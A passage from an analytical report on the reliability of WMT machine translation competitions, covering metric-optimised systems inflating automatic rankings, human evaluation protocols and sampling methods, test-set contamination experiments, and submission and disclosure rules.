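| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |

AutoRank improved in all five pairs, and the human score improved in four. For Czech–German, the human score fell by a small but statistically significant amount, which could not have been detected from AutoRank alone. For Italian, the adapted system came second in the automatic ranking, but the judges preferred three systems with AutoRanks between 4.4 and 5.2. The adaptation therefore improved the translations in most pairs but, at least for Italian, also gave the system a higher automatic rank than its quality justified. Since the developers changed several things at once, the comparison can't show how much of either effect came from MetricX.

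### The precedent at WMT24

Much the same happened a year earlier with Unbabel-Tower70B, the Tower-v2 entry optimised for COMET. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that it led all 11 automatic rankings but was in the human judges' top group of systems in only eight.

The three exceptions were Spanish, Icelandic and Chinese. For Spanish, Tower scored 88.9 and ranked between fifth and ninth, while Dubformer, with an AutoRank of 2.0, scored 93.4. For Icelandic, Tower scored 80.2 and Dubformer 84.3. The Chinese result hardly counts as a failure, since Tower's average human score of 89.6 equalled the winner's.

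Kocmi and colleagues concluded that automatic scores were biased, probably because the researchers had ranked systems with the same metric that Tower used to choose its output. For 2025 they used a broader set of metrics and changed how they combined them. These changes may have helped against a team optimising for a single metric, but Tencent's reward included both a learned metric and an LLM judge.

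### How Tencent publicised the ranking

When the organisers released the preliminary ranking in August 2025, they said it was meant to help teams write their system papers and that the human results would replace it.

Tencent's wording was less careful. The abstract of its *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (September 2025) describes its models as "ranking first in 30 out of 31 language pairs" at WMT25, without mentioning that the ranking was automatic. The count was correct and no human ranking existed yet, but a reader who didn't know how WMT works would naturally take the automatic ranking for the final result.

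The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* reported that the models scored about 4.7% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in head-to-head tests. That figure did not come from WMT25, where human judges preferred Gemini to Shy in most language pairs.

The system paper appeared in the conference proceedings in November, alongside the human results. It names AutoRank, but treats the score as a sign of superior performance and doesn't report the human ranking. It also contains two errors, both in Shy's favour. The text gives an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 31 directions, although the paper's table lists 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table also gives Shy a chrF++ score of 40.6 for that pair, but in the organisers' results Shy scored 28.8 and Gemini scored 40.6.

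Tencent has since announced, on the model page for *Hy-MT2-7B*, that it is partnering with WMT26 on a video subtitle task. It offers awards to teams that use its models in that task or in the general translation task. If Tencent trained the newer models on similar rewards, several entries could start with the same inflated scores, even if the teams themselves never optimised towards a metric.

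## Ranking systems by human judgement

When automatic scores are inflated, an organiser has to rely on human judges. How reliable their ranking is depends on who the judges are, how they score a translation, what they read, and which systems they are given to evaluate.

### Scoring one translation

Suppose a system translates the French text "Le concert de mardi est annulé. Les billets seront remboursés sous dix jours." (Tuesday's concert is cancelled, and tickets will be refunded within ten days.) It produces "The Tuesday's concert is postponed. Tickets will be refunded." A judge using MQM would probably mark three errors. The penalties below are those Freitag and colleagues proposed in 2021.

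| Error | Severity | Category | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Tuesday's" | Minor | Fluency, grammar | 1 |
| "postponed" instead of "cancelled" | Major | Accuracy, mistranslation | 5 |
| "within ten days" is missing | Major | Accuracy, omission | 5 |

The MQM score is −11, where 0 is best. Under ESA, the judge marks the same errors as minor or major without classifying them by type, then chooses a score for the whole segment. The marks don't determine that score, so one judge might give 35 because two of the three facts are wrong or incomplete, while another might give 55 because ticket holders would still know not to turn up on Tuesday.

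MQM relies less on the judge's overall impression, but its formula gives "postponed" the same penalty as most other major errors, regardless of how much harm each one does. Penalties also add up with length, so a text twice as long with the same error rate would score −22, while its ESA score might not change.

MQM has separate error categories for accuracy and style. This separation is useful when some entrants have optimised towards a metric, because Kovacs and colleagues found that such systems can lose accuracy while their style improves. ESA does not require judges to classify errors, and WMT25 used it for 14 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation.

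### Judges, texts and repeated judgements

For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues relied on partner organisations to supply the judges, whose numbers and backgrounds varied widely. To measure agreement, they had every ESA judge for a language pair complete the same control task, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' scores.

| English into | Judges | Number | Seconds per segment | Agreement |
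|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Microsoft's translators and linguists | 40 | 89.2 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | Microsoft's translators and linguists | 39 | 96.2 | 0.23 |
| Icelandic | Translators at the Árni Magnússon Institute | 5 | 62.0 | 0.69 |
| Italian | Cohere's in-house staff | 7 | 100.7 | 0.51 |
| Ukrainian | Toloka's paid crowd | 2 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Toloka's paid crowd | 3 | 40.3 | 0.96 |
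| Maasai | Toloka's paid crowd | 4 | 56.9 | 0.17 |
| Czech | Charles University linguists, researchers and students | 1 | 79.4 | none |

High agreement doesn't necessarily mean careful judging, as the dialect problem in the Arabic texts shows. Agreement can also be low when the judges are careful, because correlations fall when the translations are close in quality. The findings list only one judge for Czech, so nobody can tell how much the ranking depends on that person's preferences.

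Neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. Speed is still worth checking, because judges who work too fast to be careful can still show high agreement. The Ukrainian judges' agreement was among the higher figures, but they spent only about 0.3 seconds per source word, roughly the time it takes to read the source alone, so they can hardly have compared most translations with it closely.

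Some organisations that supplied judges also had systems in the competition. Cohere's staff judged Italian, where two versions of Cohere's Command A competed. The results don't suggest favouritism, since the judges placed CommandA-WMT lower than AutoRank had. Judges with no connection to an entrant would still be safer.

The organisers had judges score each system about 378 times for English–Japanese, which is about 189 segments judged twice. Whether the second judgement is worth its cost depends on what the organiser wants to know. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar and colleagues model a score as

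r = q + d + e

where q is the system's quality, d is how easy or hard the segment is, and e is random error. They prove that a fixed number of judgements gives a more precise average for a system if each one covers a new segment. If d and e vary equally, judging half as many segments twice increases the variance of the average by 50%.

The loss is smaller in a ranking because d cancels out when two systems translate the same segments. A second judgement also allows agreement to be measured and gives metric developers more reliable data.

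For the two MQM pairs, the organisers collected one judgement per translation. To limit fatigue, they cut documents to at most 12 source sentences and left out any whose first paragraph was longer. They split fiction into short chunks because its documents were far too long.

### From scores to ranks

Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems by their average score over all segments. They gave every segment equal weight, so a type of text with more segments counted for more. They then compared systems in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which has three steps:

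1. Subtract one system's score from the other's on each segment.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones. If the systems are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

Suppose the differences on eight segments are 5, 10, −2, 12, 7, 3, 15 and −1. Ignoring sign, the two negative differences are the smallest, so they get ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The positive ranks add up to 33. If the systems were equally good, only 10 of the 256 possible patterns of plus and minus signs would give a split at least this uneven. That probability is 3.9%, below the 5% threshold, so the difference counts as significant.

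A system's rank range extends up and down from its own place until it reaches a significantly different system.

| System | Average score | Significantly different from | Rank range | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | C and D | 1–2 | 1 |
| B | 84 | D | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | 83 | A and D | 2–3 | 1 |
| D | 75 | A, B and C | 4 | 2 |

A's range stops at 2 because C, in third place, is significantly worse. The organisers then divide the ranking into as many clusters as they can without letting ranges from different clusters overlap. B's range overlaps those of both A and C, so all three end up in one cluster even though A is significantly better than C.

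The average and the test can also order systems differently. One disastrous segment can lower an average a lot, but in the test it is only the largest of many ranks. In the Maasai results, DeepSeek-V3 had a lower average than AyaExpanse-32B (3.0 against 3.1) but a better range (4–8 against 7–13).

With 19 entries, there are 171 pairs to compare. Even if all the entries were equally good, about nine pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance, so a boundary that rests on one narrowly significant comparison is weak evidence that the systems on either side of it differ in quality.

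### Which systems reach the judges

WMT25 used AutoRank to choose which systems the human judges would evaluate, with eight places reserved for constrained entries. A system with an inflated score could therefore take the place of a better one.

For English–Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking nearly excluded a good system from human evaluation. Command A's AutoRank of 8.6 placed it fifteenth of the 18 systems that reached the judges, but the judges scored it 74.0, second only to GPT-4.1 among the systems. Seven of the 14 systems ahead of it in the automatic ranking scored below 4 with the judges.

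The three systems ranked behind Command A were small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which may have been included partly because some places were reserved for constrained systems. Command A may therefore have been close to losing its place, and one or two more entries with inflated scores could have kept it out even though it was the second-best system. The main cause of its low ranking was the metrics' failure to detect dialect, but optimising towards a metric could have the same effect.

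Nobody knows whether the cut excluded good systems in other language pairs, because the judges never saw the systems below it. An organiser who has to make a cut could also send the judges a few randomly chosen systems from below it, to estimate how often it excludes good ones.

Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the organisers would not use any metric to choose which systems the judges saw in the 2026 edition. To make this feasible, they planned to have judges look at weaker systems "less and less" as the evaluation went on.

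### Giving the best systems more judgements

An evaluation that gives every system the same number of judgements spends much of its budget on systems with no chance of winning. The method that Zouhar and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Put the segments in a fixed order.
2. Have judges score every system on the first five segments.
3. Rank the systems by their scores so far, and draw one at random with a probability proportional to 1/rank.
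4. Have a judge score that system on the next segment it hasn't yet reached, then update the ranking.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Splitting 1,000 judgements equally among 18 systems would give each about 56. If the ranking never changed, the new method would give about 286 to the leader, 143 to the second-placed system and 16 to the last, ignoring the first five segments. The fixed order ensures that any two systems share as many segments as possible, so the difference between them depends less on which texts each was given.

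The choice of 1/rank follows from how much the organiser cares about each place. Suppose that getting system m right has a weight of ωₘ, and that the system receives nₘ judgements. The aim is to minimise the weighted uncertainty

the sum over all systems of ωₘ × σ² / nₘ

for a fixed total number of judgements, where σ² is the variance of a single score. Setting the derivative for each system to the same constant gives nₘ proportional to √ωₘ. Zouhar and colleagues use ω = 1/rank², so the best share is proportional to 1/rank. An organiser who cares equally about every place would have equal weights, and equal shares would then be best.

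They measure success with a weighted version of Kendall's τ, in which each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of the two systems' weights. With four systems, swapping the top two lowers the score from 1 to −0.05, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.97. The ordinary version gives 0.67 in both cases.

To test the method, they replayed about 290,000 human judgements from 37 WMT evaluations held between 2023 and 2025. The table compares the resulting rankings with those from all the judgements, averaged over many budgets.

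| How the next system is chosen | Weighted τ | Ordinary τ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Confusion minimisation | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |

Sampling by rank removed about a third of the remaining error at the top but made the overall ranking slightly worse. Confusion minimisation chooses the system whose next judgement should do most to settle uncertain comparisons, so it doesn't waste judgements on a leader already far ahead. The upper confidence bound adds a bonus to the average of any system with few judgements, then picks the highest total. It slightly improved accuracy both at the top and overall, so it suits organisers who also care about the middle of the table.

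These figures show the accuracy achievable with a given budget. Zouhar and colleagues don't report how much time or money the improvement saves.

The order in which segments are scored can distort the averages when some systems have been scored on fewer segments than others. Suppose system A scores 60 on a hard segment and 90 on an easy one, while system B scores 65 on the hard segment and has not yet been scored on the easy one. A's average is 75 and B's is 65, although B did better on the only segment they share. This can be corrected by estimating each system's quality q and each segment's difficulty d together, using r = q + d for the score r, and filling in the missing scores. B's predicted score on the easy segment is then 95 and its average is 80. With this correction, putting the segments that were hardest for their cost first raised the weighted τ to 0.962, compared with 0.942 for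 equal shares in the same order.

Small models often rank low overall, so in a competition with a separate track for them, they would receive few judgements and the ranking within that track would be less certain. An organiser could avoid this by allocating judgements according to a system's rank within its track whenever that is better than its overall rank.

### Several translations on one screen

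Judges can also work faster if they see several translations of a text at once, because they read the source only once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of ESA, called cESA, that puts several translations of a document side by side. The judge marks the errors in each translation and scores it from 0 to 100, so the organiser can still average the scores.

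The protocol also changes the instructions. The older ones described only four points on the scale, from 0 for nonsense to 100 for perfect. The new ones use steps of 5 and describe five bands. For example, a score from 45 to 60 means the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Judges can also return to earlier screens to correct their scores.

The experiments used 97 English–Japanese segments from WMT25. In a small trial with four translations, the judges saw one translation at a time and used either the old or the new instructions. With the new instructions, the average difference between two judges' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but the time per segment rose from 151 seconds to 167.

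The main experiment compared ten translations, one of them human. Different judges worked on it, all using the new instructions.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between judges | Difference when a judge repeats a score | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

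Zouhar and colleagues recommend having judges assess three translations at once. With three, judges took the least time, agreed most closely with each other and produced the most stable ranking, meaning that rankings based on part of the data best matched the ranking based on all of it. When asked, judges said they could handle between two and four translations at once.

The 31% time saving is relative to cESA showing one translation, not to standard ESA. In the small trial, judges took 11% longer with the new instructions than with the old ones. Together, these results suggest a saving of about 24% over standard ESA, though this estimate is rough because the judges and systems differed.

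The gain in quality is modest. Judges agreed more closely with one another when they saw three translations at once, but they were no more consistent with their own earlier scores. They also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 compared with 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly. Scores for translations on the same screen were also closer together, which could mean that judges applied a more consistent standard or that they were reluctant to give different scores to translations they saw side by side.

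The other translations shown on the screen had little effect on a system's score. A stronger translation beside it lowered the score by about half a point on average. Since the organisers choose the other translations at random, this should affect most systems about equally.

### Both methods at WMT26

WMT26 used the two ideas together. Zouhar and colleagues note that the organisers used dynamic sampling live and at scale. The programme published by Machine Translate lists the findings as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

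The simulations used scores that already existed, so they could not show how judges would react to the sampling. In a live evaluation, judges see better and better translations as the sampling moves towards the leaders, and they may become stricter. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to the design of the protocol. The bands in cESA may help.

Combining the methods also weakens the protection that comes from showing each system alongside randomly chosen others. If the leaders receive most of the later judgements, they will often share a screen with other strong systems, while weak systems will get a larger share of their scores alongside systems of mixed quality. The leaders' average scores could then be slightly too low compared with the rest. This should have little effect on which system comes first, because it applies to all the leaders, but it could make the gap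 between strong and weak systems look smaller than it is.

Under unequal sampling, a weak system with few judgements will tend to have a wide rank range because there is less evidence about it. Organisers should publish the number of judgements for each system alongside its score so that readers can interpret that range.

### When the human ranking is wrong

At WMT25, human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. For Russian, the human translation scored 70.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4. The organisers had paid agencies for ordinary professional work, without the extra editing that a published or sworn translation receives. Two LLM judges also gave the Russian human translations the lowest average score among 13 language pairs, which suggests these were weak. But the low scores may only reflect a bias towards a different style.

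A second evaluation of the same translations can produce a different winner. For English–Japanese, WMT25's judges placed the human translation alone at the top. In the cESA experiment, the human translation ranked behind both Gemini and Algharb, regardless of how many translations the judges saw at once.

| English–Japanese translation | WMT25 | cESA, one at a time | cESA, three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
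| Human | 89.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Algharb | 85.7 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Mistral-Medium | 84.8 | 70.9 | 76.1 |
| Claude 4 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 78.9 |

Mistral-Medium scored 5.5 points higher than Claude 4 at WMT25 but 5.2 points lower in the experiment with one translation at a time. This may be partly because the experiment used fewer texts and no fiction. Even so, the judges in both were professionals, and a statistically significant gap with one group evidently may not hold with another. The Wilcoxon test accounts for chance in the choice of segments but not in the choice of judges.

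The instructions left unclear how judges should score Serbian translations written in the wrong script. The task required Cyrillic, but CUNI-SFT's output was entirely in Latin script and UvA-MT's almost entirely. Judges often marked every word in such segments as an error, and their scores for these segments ranged from 10 to 90. When a researcher re-annotated 40 documents, the share of UvA-MT's words marked as errors fell from 76.6% to 14.7%.

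The effect on the ranking was smaller than those figures suggest. Among the nine translations that the researcher compared, UvA-MT rose only from eighth to seventh, and CUNI-SFT stayed last. Ordinary errors that the original judges had missed, including words that don't exist in Serbian, made a larger difference. Because of them, Claude 4 fell from fifth place to eighth, and its score dropped from 85.9 to 63.2.

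An organiser could prevent the alphabet problem by converting every translation to Latin script before judging and by deducting a fixed penalty for any submitted in the wrong script. Kocmi and colleagues point out that conversion is unambiguous only from Cyrillic to Latin.

The Maasai results are the least reliable. Gemini ranked first with 9.8 points out of 100, ahead of the human translation with 9.6, and many systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. If a professional translation scores below 10, either the translation or the judging has failed, and an agreement of 0.17 gives little reason to trust the judges. Yet the 0.2-point difference between first and second place passed the significance test. Publishing the scores without a ranking would be better in such cases.

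### Could entrants optimise towards the judges?

A team could learn what the judges like and train a system to produce it, but no WMT entrant has been documented doing this deliberately. The nearest evidence comes from live public leaderboards for chatbots. Zouhar and colleagues mention earlier research which found that unequal sampling can let companies game these rankings through private testing. A WMT team has less opportunity because it submits its translations before the judging starts and can't try again.

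Teams can, however, learn a great deal from one year to the next, because the organisers publish every human judgement. Teams that optimise towards a learned metric already optimise indirectly towards past judges. As metrics get better at predicting human scores, teams will pick up more of the judges' real standards, but also more of their habits.

One such habit may be a preference for safe wording. Both protocols ask judges to mark errors, and neither gives credit for an especially good phrase, though a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this way of scoring as one reason why fiction, surprisingly, received the highest scores of any kind of text.

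The Serbian re-annotation gives some idea of how much this matters, because the researcher also marked especially idiomatic passages. These made up 5.7% of the words in GemTrans's translations and 1.0% of those in GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 ranked above GemTrans when only errors counted, but below it when the idiomatic passages counted too. This is one person's view of 40 documents, but it suggests that a team could rise in the ranking by training a system to avoid risks.

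Judges who barely read the source would also reward fluency over accuracy. Entrants already have methods that tend to favour fluency in this way, such as asking a model to keep revising its translation. An organiser could measure the problem by planting a few fluent mistranslations among the texts and counting how many the judges mark as errors. WMT25 dropped its earlier quality checks because they were expensive and unreliable, so an organiser would be wise to test the planted errors on a few careful judges first.

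## Rules for submissions and test data

Competition rules are meant to limit advantages that even careful judges can't detect from a translation, such as seeing the reference beforehand, choosing an entry from twenty attempts, or having a person correct the output. The table lists five rules that applied at WMT25.

| Rule | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New source texts every year | Training on the test translations | Collecting the texts and paying for any references |
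| Anonymous entries until the deadline | Advertising an early lead | Teams can't compare themselves with named rivals |
| One primary submission per team | Entering many variants and reporting the best | Judges never see the other variants, which might show what worked |
| A required system paper | Winning with an unexplained method | Extra work, and some companies won't reveal their methods |
| Released weights and a limit of 20 billion parameters in the constrained track | Winning through sheer size, or with a model nobody can check | Teams that can't publish their models must compete in the other track |

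### Repeated scoring on one test set

A test set contains a limited number of texts, so every score depends partly on chance. Suppose a team builds 20 equally good variants of a system, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 points better than it is. If these are COMET points, a difference of this size would imply, under the thresholds that Kocmi and colleagues estimated in 2024, about an 80% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring system, even though the variants are equally good.

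| Variants scored | Apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.75 |

Capping submissions helps only a little, since halving the number from 20 to 10 reduces the gain from luck by just 0.1 points. Hiding the scores works better, because a team that can't see which variant was lucky gains nothing on average from having many. An organiser who wants to give teams some feedback could show scores on half of the texts and rank the systems on the other half.

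A larger test set also reduces this inflation, though it doesn't help when a team reranks every sentence by a metric. Quadrupling the amount of text halves both the standard deviation and the inflation. Variants that differ only slightly have most of their random error in common, so the 0.3 in the example should include only the error that varies between them.

At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues received 96 submissions from 36 teams. The leaderboard was anonymous, which kept teams from publicising a lead, but each team could recognise its own entries. Teams chose their primary submission after the deadline, when they may already have known which variant scored best.

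The WMT26 metrics competition had stricter rules. WMT allowed each team five uploads a day, ten uploads in total and two final entries. The leaderboard compared the uploads with stand-in ratings produced by simple metrics, so a team could spot a broken file but couldn't tune its metric to the human ratings, which weren't due until about a month after the deadline.

None of this limits the scores that a team can compute for itself with a QE metric.

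### Test translations in the training data

Contamination means that test texts, or their translations, appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a translation from memory, which makes its score a poor measure of how well it would translate a new text. Contamination can easily happen by accident, because WMT publishes its test sets and developers collect training data from the web.

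In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of contamination by contaminating models on purpose. They first searched their training data for existing copies of the test examples. They counted an example as contaminated if a single matching passage covered more than 70% of its source or its translation. They removed these examples, about 10% of the total, from the test sets.

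They then trained two clean models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens of text. To create contaminated versions, they went back to an intermediate stage of each model and continued training with WMT23 test examples mixed in. They varied three things:

- whether the model saw the source, the translation or both
- whether it saw them early, in the middle, late or spread throughout the rest of training
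- whether it saw 1, 10 or 100 copies

With a few extra variants, this gave 42 conditions for each model size.

Exposure to source and translation together raised BLEU scores on WMT23 by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model's gain was 2.5 times the smaller one's. Exposure to the source or the translation alone had small and inconsistent effects.

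Test examples are also good training material, so some of the gain could have come from better translation. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on WMT24 texts, which they had not added to the training data. The average gain on WMT23 was up to 26 BLEU points larger than on WMT24, so in the worst cases most of the gain came from memorisation.

The effect of contamination also depended on when it occurred during training. In one German–English case, early contamination raised the score by about 70 BLEU points, but the gain had shrunk to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Examples spread throughout training had the largest lasting effect, and leaked test data would normally reach a model this way. Storing the source and the translation in separate files does not protect against contamination, because models that saw the two as unconnected texts still gained more than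 models that saw only the translation.

A model needs some knowledge of a language before it can benefit from test examples in its training data. When Kocyigit and colleagues left Wolof out of the ordinary training data, adding 100 copies of the test examples raised BLEU for Wolof–English only from 1.5 to 1.8.

Kocyigit and colleagues ran each condition only once, so results for single language pairs are uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference of 26 points. It is less clear how far the results apply to today's largest models. The effect grew as model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but they caution that this trend may not continue.

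An organiser can test for contamination by comparing systems on a published test set and on new texts of a similar kind. If a new system beats an older one by a wide margin on the published set but barely beats it on the new texts, contamination is a likely cause.

### What new texts can and cannot prevent

If nobody has translated a text before the competition, no model can have memorised its translation. A model may still have been trained on the source text, but the experiments suggest that this matters little.

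Texts that are new to a website may have been written much earlier. For Japanese–Chinese, the WMT25 organisers chose two stories that an online library had recently added, but the author had written them in 1938 and 1942, so a Chinese translation could already have existed. Test texts also stop being new once the organisers publish them, so the organisers have to find new ones every year.

New texts also do not stop a team from adapting its system to the test after the release. A University of Amsterdam team did this openly at WMT25, as described in *UvA-MT’s Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The team had GPT-4o-mini translate the test set's source texts several times and kept the best versions. It then trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model only on these translations and had it translate the same texts. In some widely used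 languages, the model's translations scored higher than those it had learned from.

The rules placed no limits on training data in the unconstrained track, and the team had no access to the references. But the result shows how well the model translates texts it has trained on, and the model might do less well on others. A shorter submission period would make it harder to train on the test texts. In 2025, WMT instead extended the period from one week to two, which gave small teams more time to translate a large test set (WMT, 2025).

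### Harder texts and test suites

If every system translates most of a test set well, the ranking depends on the few difficult passages, and chance affects it more. Suppose two systems score equally on 80 easy segments, and one averages 5 points higher on 20 hard ones. Its average over all 100 segments is only 1 point higher.

The WMT25 organisers used difficulty sampling. They averaged a model's difficulty estimates over the paragraphs of each document and kept the hardest documents. For the speech texts, they started with about 2,700 videos per language, discarded 90% of the excerpts, and kept about a third of the rest after checking them by hand. The manual check was necessary because the model also gives garbled text high difficulty estimates.

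The organisers had too little fiction to select from, and fiction turned out to be the easiest kind of text. Hard texts also make work harder for the professionals who write the references, and they don't represent everyday translation, so a low score doesn't mean a system is poor in normal use. Difficulty sampling doesn't stop anyone from optimising towards a metric either.

Test suites test for particular weaknesses that an average can hide. If a system gets a pronoun wrong in one segment out of 100 and loses 30 points for it, its average falls by only 0.3. A suite made up of such pronouns would expose the fault. The WMT26 programme from Machine Translate includes suites on legal terms in different varieties of German, sentence structure in Icelandic, and gender bias in translating Turkish job titles into English.

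Researchers supply source texts for test suites, the organisers mix them into the general test set, every team translates them, and the researchers evaluate the output with their own methods (WMT, 2026). Entrants don't usually know these methods in advance, which makes them hard to optimise for. In 2025 the suites added 72,449 segments across all language pairs, while the main test set had about 330 segments for most pairs from English. To limit the burden on teams, WMT26 capped each contributor at a million tokens.

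Test suites don't affect the official ranking. Kocmi (2026) confirmed on the WMT mailing list that human judges would not see them, though he hoped to make their results more prominent. A team that could identify the suite texts could therefore put less effort into them without lowering its rank.

### System papers and released weights

System papers help only if organisers enforce the requirement to submit them. The WMT25 call required one from every participant, but the findings describe it as optional and list three entries with neither a paper nor any other information. WMT26 still required the paper and replaced the abstract with a compulsory model card questionnaire (WMT, 2026). A questionnaire takes less time than an abstract, and the answers are easier to compare.

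Released weights are a stronger safeguard because others can run the model on new texts and check whether it translates them as well as the test set. The size limit keeps the constrained track open to groups without a large computing budget. Teams may still use larger models during development, for example to generate training data.

WMT26 defined the model size limit more precisely. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, but all of them count toward the limit. If a system combines several models, their sizes add up. The rules still don't specify whether that total includes a metric used to rerank the output, even though large metrics can have billions of parameters.

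Organisers may also have to wait for a model's weights. The page for one release, *WMT26 Translation Model*, was a placeholder while its developers sought internal approval to publish the model. Organisers could avoid this delay by accepting entries to the constrained track only once the weights are available.

### Whether teams must disclose the metrics they used

Neither the WMT25 nor the WMT26 call explicitly requires teams to name the metrics they used in training. Both ask for a paper that makes clear "which tools and training sets you used." A metric could count as a tool, but a team that sees COMET filtering as routine might not think to mention it.

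The WMT25 form collected some of this information, since the findings give the number of teams that reported using MBR decoding or quality estimation. WMT describes the 2026 questionnaire as similar. WMT (2025) set a more specific rule for WMT25's multilingual instruction task, requiring teams to disclose their exact prompt preamble, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the decoding algorithm.

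The main argument for a disclosure rule is that organisers need the information to interpret automatic scores. At WMT24, Kocmi and colleagues could suggest why Unbabel's entry had such high automatic scores because they knew it had used COMET to choose its output. With the same information about every entry, organisers could recompute a ranking without the metrics a team had used, or test whether a metric becomes less accurate when teams optimise for it. Many teams already disclose this voluntarily. Tencent published the exact weights in its reward, and Wu and colleagues describe their use of LLM judges in the abstract of their WMT26 paper.

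There are several arguments against requiring teams to disclose the metrics they used. A company may regard its reward function as a trade secret and not enter, or give a vague answer that nobody can check. If readers mark down every system that used a metric, teams that answer honestly suffer most. Some teams also don't know the full answer. WMT26 recommended that entrants build on earlier constrained systems, including Tencent's Hunyuan, so a team could start from a model trained on XCOMET without using a metric itself. The rule also wouldn't apply to the 24 systems that the organisers added to WMT25, such as Gemini and GPT-4.1, because their developers hadn't entered the competition.

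A disclosure rule seems worthwhile if organisers use the answers for analysis and not to penalise entries. It would add only a few questions to a form that teams already fill in. The form should ask separately about filtering data, training, choosing between versions of a model and selecting the final output, as well as which existing model the team started from. Teams should be allowed to answer "don't know".

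### What WMT26 changed in its results and references

WMT26 released no preliminary automatic ranking, so no team could advertise an official first place that human judges might later overturn. But Kocmi and colleagues had released the 2025 ranking to help teams write their papers. Without early results, a team has to evaluate its own system before the human results arrive, and may choose metrics that favour it.

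WMT26 also planned to leave many language pairs without a human reference. This saves money and means that no professional translation can leak into future training data, but it also removes the protection of a secret reference. For some pairs, a program instead selects a pseudo-reference from machine translations. If it picks output from a model that an entrant also used, a reference-based metric will favour that entrant.

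Another change was to add instructions to each text, such as using a glossary, keeping HTML tags or producing valid JSON (a structured data format). Judges were to treat a failure to follow them as a translation error. Organisers can check whether tags are intact or JSON is valid with a simple program instead of a learned metric, and fluent wording won't affect the result.

### The model compression task

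WMT26's model compression task, in which teams shrink a large language model while trying to preserve its translation quality, still relies on automatic scores. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 teams and three language pairs.

The main precaution is to have teams submit a complete working system, not just translations. The organisers run every system on the same type of graphics processor, so nobody can correct the output by hand or secretly use a larger model. They can also inspect the code. In one case they found that a system stopped after 150 tokens, which cut off longer paragraphs and explained part of its low score.

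The organisers report quality, size and speed separately and, under WMT's rules, compare systems by Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier for quality and speed if no other system is better at both. Reranking may raise a system's quality score, but the extra time it takes will show in the speed results.

The organisers had no reference translations when they wrote the findings, so they measured quality with CometKiwi and checked the results against the reference-free version of MetricX. The table shows why one metric would not have been enough. Higher CometKiwi scores and lower MetricX scores indicate better quality.

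| System | Czech–German, CometKiwi | Czech–German, MetricX | English–Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi | English–Egyptian Arabic, MetricX | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 12B | 56.3 | 6.3 | 61.5 | 5.4 | 735 |
| TahomaMT, 4-bit | 54.9 | 6.5 | 62.1 | 5.5 | 4,890 |
| TahomaMT, 4-bit, best of four | 56.1 | 6.5 | 64.3 | 5.1 | 2,210 |
| Vicomtech, 25% pruned | 53.7 | 10.4 | 70.7 | 5.6 | 5,015 |

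The Vicomtech team removed a quarter of the units in one type of layer. This clearly damaged the Czech–German translations, yet for Egyptian Arabic the system scored 9 points higher than the original model on CometKiwi and slightly worse on MetricX. This may be because the system wrote in a different variety of Arabic or another language, which CometKiwi can't detect, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

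The two metrics are less useful for judging TahomaMT, which used a QE model to choose the best of four translations. Its Arabic output scored higher than the original model's on both metrics, although compression normally reduces quality. The organisers' two metrics are also QE models, so they may share an error with the one used for selection. Gowda and colleagues acknowledge that "reference-free metrics can be gamed" and plan to add reference-based scores and an LLM judge once references are available.

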